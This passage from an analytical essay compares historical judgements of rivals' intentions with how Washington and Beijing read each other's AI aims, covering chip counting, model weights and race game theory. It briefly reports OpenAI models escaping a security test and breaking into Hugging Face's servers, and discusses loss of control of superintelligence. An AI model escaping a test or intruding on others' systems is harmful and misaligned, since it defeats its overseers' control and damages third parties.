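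A better method is to include crises that ended peacefully. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub used declassified documents to measure how sure American officials were about their opponents' military characteristics in Cold War crises. He found that certainty favoured peace only when the evidence justified it. Officials were most likely to be overconfident when the people preparing the estimates excluded those in charge of diplomacy, and when leaders had no combat experience. His data concern military characteristics, which are easier to check than intentions, and crises are unusual situations. Still, his distinction between justified and unjustified certainty would be useful in judging intentions too, since Rumbold and Chamberlain were both fairly confident but only Rumbold had good grounds.

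### The earlier cases side by side

The next table applies the four questions about judging a rival to fourteen judgements from the 1890s to the 1980s. The second column gives the main evidence and whether a rival with different intentions could easily have produced it.

| Who judged, and what | Evidence, and could a different rival have produced it? | What the rival's records and later conduct show | Did policy follow? | Verdict |
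|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-term aims** | | | | |
| Crowe, 1907: Germany is seeking dominance or drifting | Twenty years of demands. Yes. | A fleet aimed at Britain, but otherwise a confused policy | Partly | Partly right |
| Roosevelt, 1923: Japan can be trusted | Withdrawals from Shandong and Siberia. Not easily. | The cabinet preferred trade, but many officers did not. | He was out of office. | Right at the time |
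| Rumbold, 1933: Hitler wants conquest in the east | *Mein Kampf* and military training. Not easily. | Hitler had told his commanders the same. | Slowly | Right |
| Chamberlain, 1938: Hitler's aims are limited | A personal impression, and claims to German areas. Yes. | He had planned since 1937 to take all of Czechoslovakia. | Yes | Wrong |
| Hornbeck, April 1941: Japan will not soon give up expansion | Ten years of conquest. Not easily. | Tokyo approved a move south in July. | Yes | Right |
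| Kennan, 1946: Moscow is expansionist but cautious | Soviet doctrine and Russian history. Yes. | A secret order on Iran, and a retreat there. Korea counts against caution. | Yes, in a more military form | Mostly right |
| Novikov, 1946: Washington wants world domination and is preparing for war | Bases and budgets. Yes. | No plan to start a war | Unclear | Wrong |
| Gates and Weinberger, 1987–88: Soviet aims have not changed | Soviet forces and beliefs. Yes. | Little sign of a plan to recover and compete again | Partly | Wrong |
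| Reagan and Shultz, 1988: Soviet aims have changed | Contested elections and a withdrawal. Not easily, taken together. | Gorbachev let Eastern Europe go. | Partly | Right |
| **Next moves** | | | | |
| Salisbury, 1896: war with America is more than a possibility | Olney's claims. Yes. | Washington accepted arbitration. | Yes | Doubtful |
| Bethmann, 1912–14: Britain may stay neutral | Years of negotiation. Yes. | The cabinet was undecided until August 1914. | Yes | Wrong |
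| Hitler, 1939: Britain will not fight for Poland | Munich, and no loan to Poland. Yes. | Chamberlain had changed his mind. | Yes | Wrong |
| Hornbeck, November 1941: war is unlikely by mid-December | Japan's weakness. Yes. | Tokyo had set a deadline of 30 November. | The American note had already gone. | Wrong |
| Japan's leaders, 1941: Americans may lose heart | American divisions over the war. Yes. | The attack united them. | Yes | Wrong |

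Five of the nine judgements about long-term aims were right or mostly right, but none of the five about a rival's next move was clearly right. This is partly to be expected, because aims usually change slowly and leave evidence in many places, while a next move may depend on a decision the rival has not yet made, and often on what the observer does first. Hitler, Hornbeck and the Japanese leaders all gave too little weight to how their own side's actions looked from abroad. The real gap may also be smaller, because historians study forecasts of a rival's next move precisely when a war has proved them wrong.

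The people who judged correctly often had little influence. Rumbold was an ambassador near the end of his career and Roosevelt was a private citizen. Leaders such as Chamberlain and Hitler could act on their own judgements at once, and they had the most reason to trust a personal impression over a report.

In four rows, a rival with different intentions could not easily have produced the same evidence, and all four judgements were right. Of the other ten judgements, only Kennan's was right. This match is too close to take at face value, because anyone who fills in the second column already knows whether the judgement was right, and evidence tends to look stronger once events have confirmed it. A fairer test would give coders the documents without telling them what happened next, though it would be hard to find historians who don't already know the outcome of cases as famous as Munich.

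### How much depends on the coder

In the table, five of the fourteen judgments are coded as right, or 36%. A stricter coder could accept the same facts but count Kennan and Roosevelt as wrong, because Kennan failed to foresee the Korean War and Japan attacked the United States eighteen years after Roosevelt said it could be trusted. That would leave three out of fourteen, or 21%.

A generous coder could instead count Crowe, Salisbury, Hornbeck and Bethmann as right, which would make nine out of fourteen, or 64%. Crowe was right that the fleet was a threat to Britain. Salisbury stopped short of predicting a war, Hornbeck's odds implied a 17% chance of war, and Bethmann could hardly have known what a British cabinet would do before it had decided.

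The choice of cases matters as much. British officials in the 1880s correctly judged that Bismarck's Germany was a satisfied power, but their judgement is not included because nothing dramatic followed. Adding a dozen such judgements would raise the score considerably.

Historians also disagree about what the great powers intended. Crowe's judgment of Germany looks more accurate if Fischer is right about German aims than if Ferguson is. Kennan's judgment of Stalin looks more accurate on Gaddis's account than on Leffler's. Rosato can fairly say that contemporaries had little chance of knowing what scholars with open archives still dispute, but the same dispute makes it hard to show that the contemporaries were wrong.

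Irfan raises the related question of whether several leaders' intentions add up to the intentions of a state. Roosevelt's 1923 judgment of Japan was right if "Japan" means its cabinet and wrong if it means the officers who later seized Manchuria.

Coders face the same choices when they judge a present-day rival. In letters to *International Security*, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) argued over an article that had used Chinese statements to show that Beijing's intentions had been consistent over time. One objection was that China had become more willing to take risks as its power grew, and that the article seriously overlooked China's clashes with its neighbours. Coders could therefore reach different verdicts on the same government, without miscounting, depending on whether they count statements or clashes.

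*Predicting The Past* (2026) suggests a way to check such verdicts. It treats a historian's interpretation as a prediction about events missing from the record, which later discoveries can test. One of its examples is new evidence from archives on both sides of the Atlantic that Britain's war debts to the United States caused diplomatic tension for decades longer than an earlier account had implied. Judgments about intentions could be tested the same way. Before the Soviet archives opened, a historian could have written down what Stalin's cables would show about the treaty Byrnes offered on Germany, and how confident they were. A few dozen such predictions, from historians on both sides, would reveal more about whose coding to trust than further debate about Crowe would.

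## How Washington and Beijing read each other's AI aims

Historians can check Kennan's claims against Stalin's cables, but people outside Beijing will probably not see the Politburo's writings on artificial intelligence for decades. Chinese analysts cannot see most of what American officials write either, so each side has to judge its rival's aims from published plans, speeches, export rules and the products of the other's companies.

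Much of the argument is about whether the other side is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI, and some people think the first country to build it could dominate all the others.

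A government with limited aims might race if it feared what its rival would do after winning, so a race would not prove that either country wants to dominate. Americans who ask whether China is racing often take a yes to mean that it also wants to dominate.

### Three American views of China

Some Americans think China is racing for superintelligence and the power it would bring. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that the United States should compete fiercely. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent and thought a healthy lead would give Americans time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would not attack before the United States built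 superintelligence, and that Washington could then impose its terms without unacceptable harm.

This view depends on a theory about technology as well as one about China. Qian explains in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that many people in Washington and San Francisco expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI learns to do AI research and each generation builds a better one. They think the country where this begins will gain a growing lead. Someone who believes this may want to stay ahead whatever Beijing intends, which is the kind of reasoning Kissinger found in Crowe.

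Other Americans think China mainly wants AI to make its economy more productive, and for years many of them found this reassuring. In December 2025 Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, said "thank god" the Chinese government did not strike him as "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. He worried about what would happen if it became convinced, because a latecomer would have to pay more to catch up.

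The remaining view is that Beijing has not settled on an aim. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) say the government has alternated between promoting AI and controlling it since 2017, depending on how it rated China's technology and economy at the time. If they are right, China's aims depend partly on how far its leaders think the country lags behind, and American policy affects that perception.

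### What Beijing has put in writing

The best documentary evidence that the Chinese government wants AGI is part of one sentence in its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026. The government wants the country to "explore pathways toward" AGI, along with other kinds of AI research. Qian points out that Beijing used the same Chinese term in 2017, when readers could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI. That reading is much harder to believe now because the new plan lists general-purpose models separately. But "explore" is a mild verb, and AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary.

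Official Chinese writing discusses using AI far more than it discusses AGI. The plan calls for fully implementing "AI Plus", a programme to spread the technology through industry, research and public life. Xinhua's *China's AI reality goes beyond market volatility* (2026) values China's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion) in 2025, up 40% in a year, and reports that over 30% of large industrial firms have adopted AI. People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) presents the technology as a new engine of development.

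All this fits a government that wants growth, but it also fits one that is racing, because a large industry brings in money and data for better models. The industry's size also doesn't indicate how much Chinese firms spend on frontier models.

Some writing in the party press describes AI as a race. In *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* ("Letting the AI steed run fast and steadily"), Chen and Li (2026) wrote in August that AI development increasingly looked like a winner-takes-all contest. Once one side's ecosystem was in place, it would lock others out, so a country that was one step slow could find itself on the defensive. They wanted China to seize the commanding heights of the frontier. They seem to mean a race for industries and markets, though Americans looking for evidence that China is racing have found it in this essay. Chen and Li gave as much space to safety, and they were researchers contributing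 an essay, not officials announcing a policy.

In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a discussion in the party theory journal Hongqi Wengao of what people need as AI gets stronger, one contributor called AI a tool of production with no mind. He also wanted China to lead rather than follow. He thought China had the electricity, factories and data, but still depended on foreigners for the best training chips. He hoped this pressure would push Chinese researchers to find a cheaper approach than the Western one of piling up computing power.

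Chinese interest in AGI goes back years. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research*, an older study from Georgetown University, describes about 30 organisations working in fields named in the 2017 national AI plan, including brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. The study presents this work as a path towards general AI. The 2017 plan also set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. This goal is ambitious but not necessarily expansionist. Germany's lead in chemicals before 1914, for example, did not take away any other country's independence.

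The idea of AGI has reached China's top leaders. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping. By AGI, Zheng means a machine that senses its physical and social surroundings, acts on them and adjusts to what happens, rather than only processing data. The briefing shows that China's leaders have heard from someone who takes AGI seriously, but not that they have adopted it as a goal.

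### What Chinese laboratories are doing

The evidence for a race is stronger among companies and laboratories. In January 2026 Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, held a conference called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

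Qian collects more examples, and they point in several directions:

| Organisation | Type | What it has said or done |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Company | Placed internal bets on three paths to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle several kinds of input |
| MiniMax | Company | Reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its newly committed code |
| Alibaba | Company | Its chief executive expects AI to improve itself through use in the physical world |
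| Huawei | Company | Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, says China's focus is on practical problems |
| Shanghai Innovation Institute | State-backed laboratory | Reported a system that found over 100 new neural network designs in two days |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | State-affiliated laboratory | Expects AGI to come mainly through models that predict how the physical world will change |

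Some of this talk about AGI is backed by money. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud computing and AI. But a company may pursue AGI for profit, or talk about it to attract investors. Zhipu's chief executive described his path to AGI just before the company sold shares to the public.

Many of the Chinese researchers Qian quotes also want something different from what Americans fear. They think human-level intelligence needs a body, so that an AI can act in the world, see what happens and learn from it. An AI that learns this way would improve more slowly than software that rewrites software. The approach also suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips, as Qian notes, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers believe the theory and how much they are making the best of their situation.

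The two state-linked laboratories show why it is hard to separate the government's aims from everyone else's. State-backed researchers justify work on AGI in the language of AI Plus, so Beijing may be paying for AGI research that it thinks of as help for industry. Qian suspects that officials support robots because the workforce is shrinking. An American who traced the money to a state programme might wrongly conclude that the state shared the scientists' goal.

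### The *Qiushi* warning

A few days before Donald Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the Communist Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning about an "intelligence explosion". Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, to mean a burst of intelligence. According to jacquesthibs's summary, the article said AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

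The idea had already appeared in the party press. In January the *People's Daily* ran *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), an interview about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said it would be better to slow down a little and secure the foundations than to lead humanity into a disaster it could not recover from. Zeng was speaking for himself, and articles in *Qiushi* were usually calmer. One published there in July, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool"; Wen, 2026), introduced AI as a strategic technology leading a new industrial transformation.

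The November article makes it harder to argue that Beijing sees AI only as a way to raise output, but it helps much less in deciding between the other two views. A government that believes an intelligence explosion is possible has a reason to slow everyone down, and also a reason to make sure the explosion does not happen in the United States first. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may have expressed the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Beijing gave up nothing by publishing it, and with a summit days away, it may have been meant partly for American readers.

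### Who says there is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this passage, add that some of these people probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and would benefit from policies that help them compete.

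This is a good reason to be suspicious of the story, but the story could still be true. Vansittart, for example, would have distrusted almost any German government, but he was right about Hitler. Chen and Li's essay also shows that Chinese writers can talk about winners and losers without American prompting, though the contest they describe is not quite the one Ó hÉigeartaigh has in mind.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They note that China is not obviously talking or acting in public as though it were trying to get there before the United States, and that neither country has imposed the level of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race.

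Beijing's lack of race talk is weak evidence that China is not racing. Qian shows that Chinese laboratories can do much of what Americans mean by recursive self-improvement without using the phrase, because automating code is useful whatever one believes about AGI. The Wire China calls it a misconception that Beijing's interest in economic uses means China is not serious about AGI. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of governments that were not racing and 60% of those that were would talk about AI roughly as Beijing does. An observer who was 50% confident that China was not racing should then become only 60% confident after hearing how Beijing talks.

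The lack of secrecy is better evidence. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, including Americans. If Beijing expected the first country with superintelligence to rule the others, it would probably have stopped them. But it might have let them publish anyway, because publishing has advantages for a country that is behind. Di argues in *China's AI Strategy* that open models bring foreign developers and poorer countries under China's influence. A laboratory can also publish one model while keeping secret how it is building the next.

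The best case that China is racing rests on the new wording in the Five-Year Plan and the work at companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax. This is fairly strong evidence that several Chinese companies want AGI and are trying to automate their way to it. It is much weaker evidence that the government has decided to race, and Qian's description of Beijing as "AGI-curious" fits better. Beijing's position could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the American story that it is already racing takes hold, which would make the story appear to have been correct from the start.

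### What Chinese observers think the United States wants

American leaders often say openly that they want to win at AI, so Chinese analysts hardly need to infer it. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and has said it wants "global AI dominance". Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who does not speak for the government, wrote in August 2026 about the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals.

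Some of this talk is aimed at a domestic audience. Trump and other opponents of AI regulation often argue that new rules would let China catch up, and that argument would help them oppose regulation even if they had never thought about superintelligence. But a Chinese official could reasonably reply that Trump may mean it when he keeps promising dominance.

The export controls are more expensive for Americans than a slogan, because chip companies lose sales. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later the government restricted their sale to China. Xinhua treats such controls as proof that the West regards Chinese AI as a strategic threat, and asks why anyone would work so hard to contain an industry that was only a bubble.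 (This is not much of an argument about bubbles. Governments can be wrong about what is worth containing.)

The controls are still ambiguous evidence of American aims. A government that only wanted to keep chips out of Chinese weapons would have imposed some of them, and so would one that wanted to keep China behind permanently. Sullivan's remark fits the second aim better.

Trump later loosened the controls several times, and in December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under conditions. Rendall and colleagues reasonably infer that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. But Beijing could have read the loosening differently, because when the administration allowed sales of a weaker chip in July 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to sell the Chinese enough to get their developers "addicted" to American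 technology.

Chinese writers disagree about what drives the Americans. Di thinks the United States is gambling on a speculative breakthrough while China builds things that make money. In the January interview, the *People's Daily* commentator Peng Fei said that some developed countries were pressing the accelerator to the floor on superintelligence. Zeng warned against an arms race and said that countries with advanced technology had a particular duty to prevent one. Neither Peng nor Zeng names the countries, but few besides the United States fit their descriptions.

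Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on *Qiushi*'s website, describes the Americans as careless. Earlier in July, OpenAI models had escaped from a security test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong blamed the American government for leaving AI development to the market and paying little attention to safety. That may be a fair criticism of American policy, but the accident is little evidence of what Washington wants, because it happened inside one company, during a test for which the company had deliberately lowered its safeguards.

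By September, American AI companies and their government disagreed about slowing AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed that the industry "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, while Trump played down calls for a slowdown. In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that China dismissed the companies' warnings as "fearmongering". She thinks Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart than about AI acting on its own. Two months later, *Qiushi* printed its own warning about human survival.

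Commentators in both countries thus tend to describe the other side as reckless and their own as responsible. Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) expands on Xi's remark that AI should be like a fine horse, running both fast and steadily. An American reader might notice "fast", although the author would probably point to "steadily". The commentary also complains about countries that set up technology barriers and politicise scientific cooperation.

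A report by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research arm of the Ministry of State Security, takes a harder view of the rivalry as a whole. According to *Lost in Translation* (Garcia, 2026), the report calls the present a "strategic stalemate", Mao Zedong's term for the middle stage of a long war, when the weaker side builds up its strength until it can go on the offensive. Garcia concludes that Beijing sees better relations with Washington as a pause in a longer struggle.

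Garcia's better evidence is that the report fits the whole history of the rivalry since the Cold War into Mao's stages. The vocabulary alone would not prove Garcia's point, because Chinese writers borrow from Mao for many purposes. Di, for example, compares giving away AI models to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. But the report is about American and Chinese power in general and contains little about whether Beijing wants superintelligence.

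### The carrier that moved away

A government's attempt to reassure its rival can also fail because the two sides see the same act differently. In the 2010s, Michael Swaine helped organise a closed-door simulation, paid for by the US military, in which American and Chinese players responded to a dispute at sea between China and the Philippines. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recounts that the Americans moved an aircraft carrier away from the area and expected this to calm Beijing. The Chinese team was deeply alarmed because it thought the carrier was now ideally placed to launch combat operations and harder to attack.

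Swaine tells the story to show how suspicion can make reassurance look like a threat. But the Chinese players had reason to be suspicious. An American commander who was planning to attack might well have moved the carrier to the same place, so the move was poor evidence of peaceful aims. Sending the carrier home would have been better evidence. The story also covers only one move in one game, and the players did not have to live with the consequences.

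Swaine sees a similar ambiguity in real American policy. In the National Defense Strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon denied wanting to dominate, strangle or humiliate China. But it also called for a strong defence along the chain of islands from Korea to Southeast Asia and for a favourable balance of power in Asia. Swaine thinks the strategy still implies containing China with superior force, and a suspicious reader in Beijing could easily agree.

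AI companies could easily repeat the mistake with the carrier. If an American lab withheld a powerful model for safety reasons but kept using it for its own research, the lab might think it was showing restraint. But Chinese observers would see that the Americans' best system had disappeared from view.

### Three meetings and two accounts

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, both endorsed "constructive strategic stability", a Chinese phrase that Xi presented as a framework for the next three years. Swaine observes that Beijing has offered broad principles and both governments have announced specific projects, but that neither has publicly explained how political assurances would lead to restraint the other could verify. After Xi's state visit to the United States in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents (Axios, *U.S.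 and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

The two governments' accounts differed most after they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not explain them. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Voice of America found no written statement from the talks that included this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). Catherine Thorbecke reports that the Chinese record of the meeting included a statement that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (*The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). jacquesthibs describes that record as short and thin on detail.

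Bessent's version would limit how armed forces use AI. The Chinese version is general enough to apply to a chatbot, and Zhong had used nearly the same words in July about AI that escapes its makers' control. The Americans may have overstated what Xi accepted, or the Chinese may have left out a military promise that they did not want to publicise. Or the two leaders may have had a friendly conversation that each side remembered differently.

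In November 2024, Washington and Beijing both reported that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither account proves that the two countries will keep to this, but each government at least knows what the other has said in public.

Washington and Beijing may learn more about each other's intentions from the incident channel than from anything their leaders said in Shenzhen. Governments do not like to tell a rival that one of their own companies has lost control of an AI system, so a prompt report from either side, before the news gets out, would be stronger evidence of its intentions than a speech about safety.

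## Where lessons from territorial rivalry fail for AI

Governments would value a prompt report of an AI accident partly because they have little other evidence about a rival's AI. By contrast, British officers could count German battleships, and NATO could watch Soviet tank divisions leave East Germany. The older cases show how to judge a rival from such visible evidence, so they apply to AI only as far as AI produces something similar.

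| What helps an observer | Warships before 1914 | Soviet forces in the 1980s | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Battleships, which took years to build | Missiles and tank divisions | Large data centres, but not copies of a model or better methods |
| Separate uses for attack and defence | Partly. A fleet could protect or threaten. | Partly. Front-line tanks suited an invasion. | Hardly at all |
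| Concessions that are limited and slow to reverse | Fewer ships next year | Disbanded divisions | Few, mostly involving chips |
| Time to correct a mistake | Years | Months or years | Unknown |
| A government that chooses what to build | Yes | Yes | Only in part |

### What an observer can count

Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. But chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, are easier to count than the models themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a thorough search would still leave about a million chips without a known owner.

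Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of cooling. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip researchers use as a unit) draws about ten megawatts, and its cooling towers look odd beside such a small building. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government trying hard could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

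A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are much harder to track than missiles. An inspector who watched the Soviet Union destroy a missile knew that it had one fewer, but nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model's weights. Training scatters copies across many chips, and the weights are easy to move. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts those of the largest openly available models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it.

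Better training methods make even an accurate count of chips less informative. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, in two years it would take about 11,000 at the slower rate and 28 at the faster one. Tirpitz had no comparable way to multiply the strength of a battleship every year.

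### Attack, defence and ordinary business

AI mostly fails one of Montgomery's two conditions for safe reassurance, that observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's. Patell and Guest (2026) add in *Demonstrating Restraint* that even a model with no obvious military skills could do research that leads to a weapon. Analysts disagree about whether AI meets the other condition, an even balance between attack and defence. Some fear AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, while the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts.

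Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easier to identify than military AI in general. They draw on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's theory that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones and the rest of the economy does not depend on the technology. Inspectors can then check for cheating without learning many other secrets. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but they argue that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres and that nobody would depend on a superintelligence that did not yet exist.

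This distinction is weaker than it looks, because the companies that want to build superintelligence also sell AI to the public and use much the same methods for both. An inspector could recognise a huge training run without knowing whether the developer wanted a better coding assistant or a decisive weapon, and the developer might want both. A limit on the size of training runs would at least spare inspectors from judging each run's purpose.

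### Undoing a concession or a mistake

A good concession is small enough that the state making it would survive if its rival cheated, and takes long enough to reverse that the rival would have some warning. Many possible AI concessions fail one of these tests. A company can resume paused training the same day, but it can never take back model weights it has published. Barnett rates fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model, six difficult to reverse, and four reversible. The reversible ones are mostly political, such as a state's refusal to accept inspections. Destroying chips is the AI concession most like disbanding a tank division, because the owner would need time to replace the chips.

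Britain realised its mistake about Hitler in March 1939 and still had fourteen months before Germany attacked in the west. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, a slight lead could become an overwhelming one in less time than that. Rendall and colleagues allow that superintelligence might also develop slowly enough for states to adapt. Barnett recommends acting early because he expects no clear warning either way. He argues that nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do, or how many untracked chips would be too many.

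Barnett's own proposals, such as tracking chips and sharing information, would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small. But the same argument for acting before there is evidence could justify sabotaging a rival's data centres. A government that always followed it would also act against rivals that meant no harm.

### What companies reveal about governments

Navies ordered the battleships of 1914, including the many that private shipyards built. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to build, and a CSET brief on costly signals warns that their motives may differ from those of their home governments. A powerful new model is therefore weak evidence of what a government wants, though it is good evidence of what the government might soon be able to buy.

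Foreign observers can easily mistake a private company for an arm of the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind as an extension of American state power after its program AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go. They had some reason to think so, since the US government can and does buy from such companies. The Pentagon has since awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

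### Whether a race defeats itself

People who want to race for superintelligence usually assume that it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that even nuclear weapons could not deter that country. They also assume that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that racing would then be self-defeating.

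If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has a reason to attack American data centres before the project succeeds. The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not see the stakes, did not know how advanced the project was, or expected to win. But if China did not see the stakes, it would not be racing, and the United States would have no race to win. A project this large would be hard to hide. And if China expected to win, the race would be close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that was supposed to allow time for safety work. Successful Chinese spying would shrink the American lead, while failed spying would give China more reason to attack.

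Katzke and Futerman describe two further dangers. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would be a catastrophe, and the sudden progress that made it so powerful would leave its makers little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, so even poor verification would be enough to justify it.

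The answer depends heavily on the figures. Suppose winning alone is worth 9 instead of 2, and being left behind costs 100. Both states do best by holding back together, so this is still a trust dilemma, but each now has to be 99% sure that the other will hold back. A government that believed defeat would end its independence would choose figures closer to these.

Another of their examples shows how a government might decide whether to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If Americans consider both outcomes equally bad and worse than any other, racing looks safer. Adding a 15% chance that racing leads to an equally disastrous war raises the total risk of racing to 23.5%, which reverses the result.

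The case against racing therefore depends a good deal on the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that racing would lead to war: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over harmless-looking data centres. But they add that a government might take the risk if it saw its rival's AI improving explosively. Japan attacked in 1941 while it still had oil, and a country falling behind in AI could reason the same way.

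The assumption that AI would give one side a decisive advantage is also doubtful, since spying or countermeasures might keep rivals roughly level. Racing would then bring less reward, but it would also give the other side less reason to attack. Governments could still compete for an ordinary technological lead, and Katzke and Futerman do not argue against that kind of competition.

Katzke and Futerman also treat a state as if it had a single interest. Citizens have good reason to fear a superintelligence that puts all power in a few hands, but a leader who expects to be one of those few may welcome it. Katzke and Futerman have a strong case against anyone who accepts their assumptions and agrees that superintelligence would be hard to control, but they do not show that the people making the decision will agree.

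### A danger that rivals share

When Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, France lost what Germany gained, but a superintelligence that escaped control could ruin both its makers and their rivals. Nuclear war also threatened both sides, but it could begin only if someone launched a weapon, whereas a developer could lose control of an AI without anyone choosing to do harm. Experts disagree about the risk. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

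This shared danger makes it more harmful to suspect a harmless rival. Richard Perle thought that a country that armed needlessly would only waste money. But a country that raced needlessly to build AI might also cut short the safety work that would have prevented a disaster. Trusting an aggressive rival becomes more dangerous too, because its accidents could do as much harm as its victories. Even a country that correctly judges its rival to be peaceful still has reason to worry if that rival is careless.

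Invented figures show how these effects work in opposite directions. Suppose again that a government loses 20 by racing but avoids a loss of 100 if its rival is expansionist. It should then race if the chance that the rival is expansionist is above 20%. If racing also brings a 5% chance of a disaster that would lose it 1,000, the expected loss from racing rises to 70, and the threshold rises to 70%. Now suppose that an expansionist rival, left to race alone, would have a 10% chance of causing the same disaster. The expected loss from wrongly trusting that rival doubles to 200, and the threshold falls to 35%. This last step assumes that the government could prevent the rival's disaster by racing. If it couldn't, the threshold returns to 70%.

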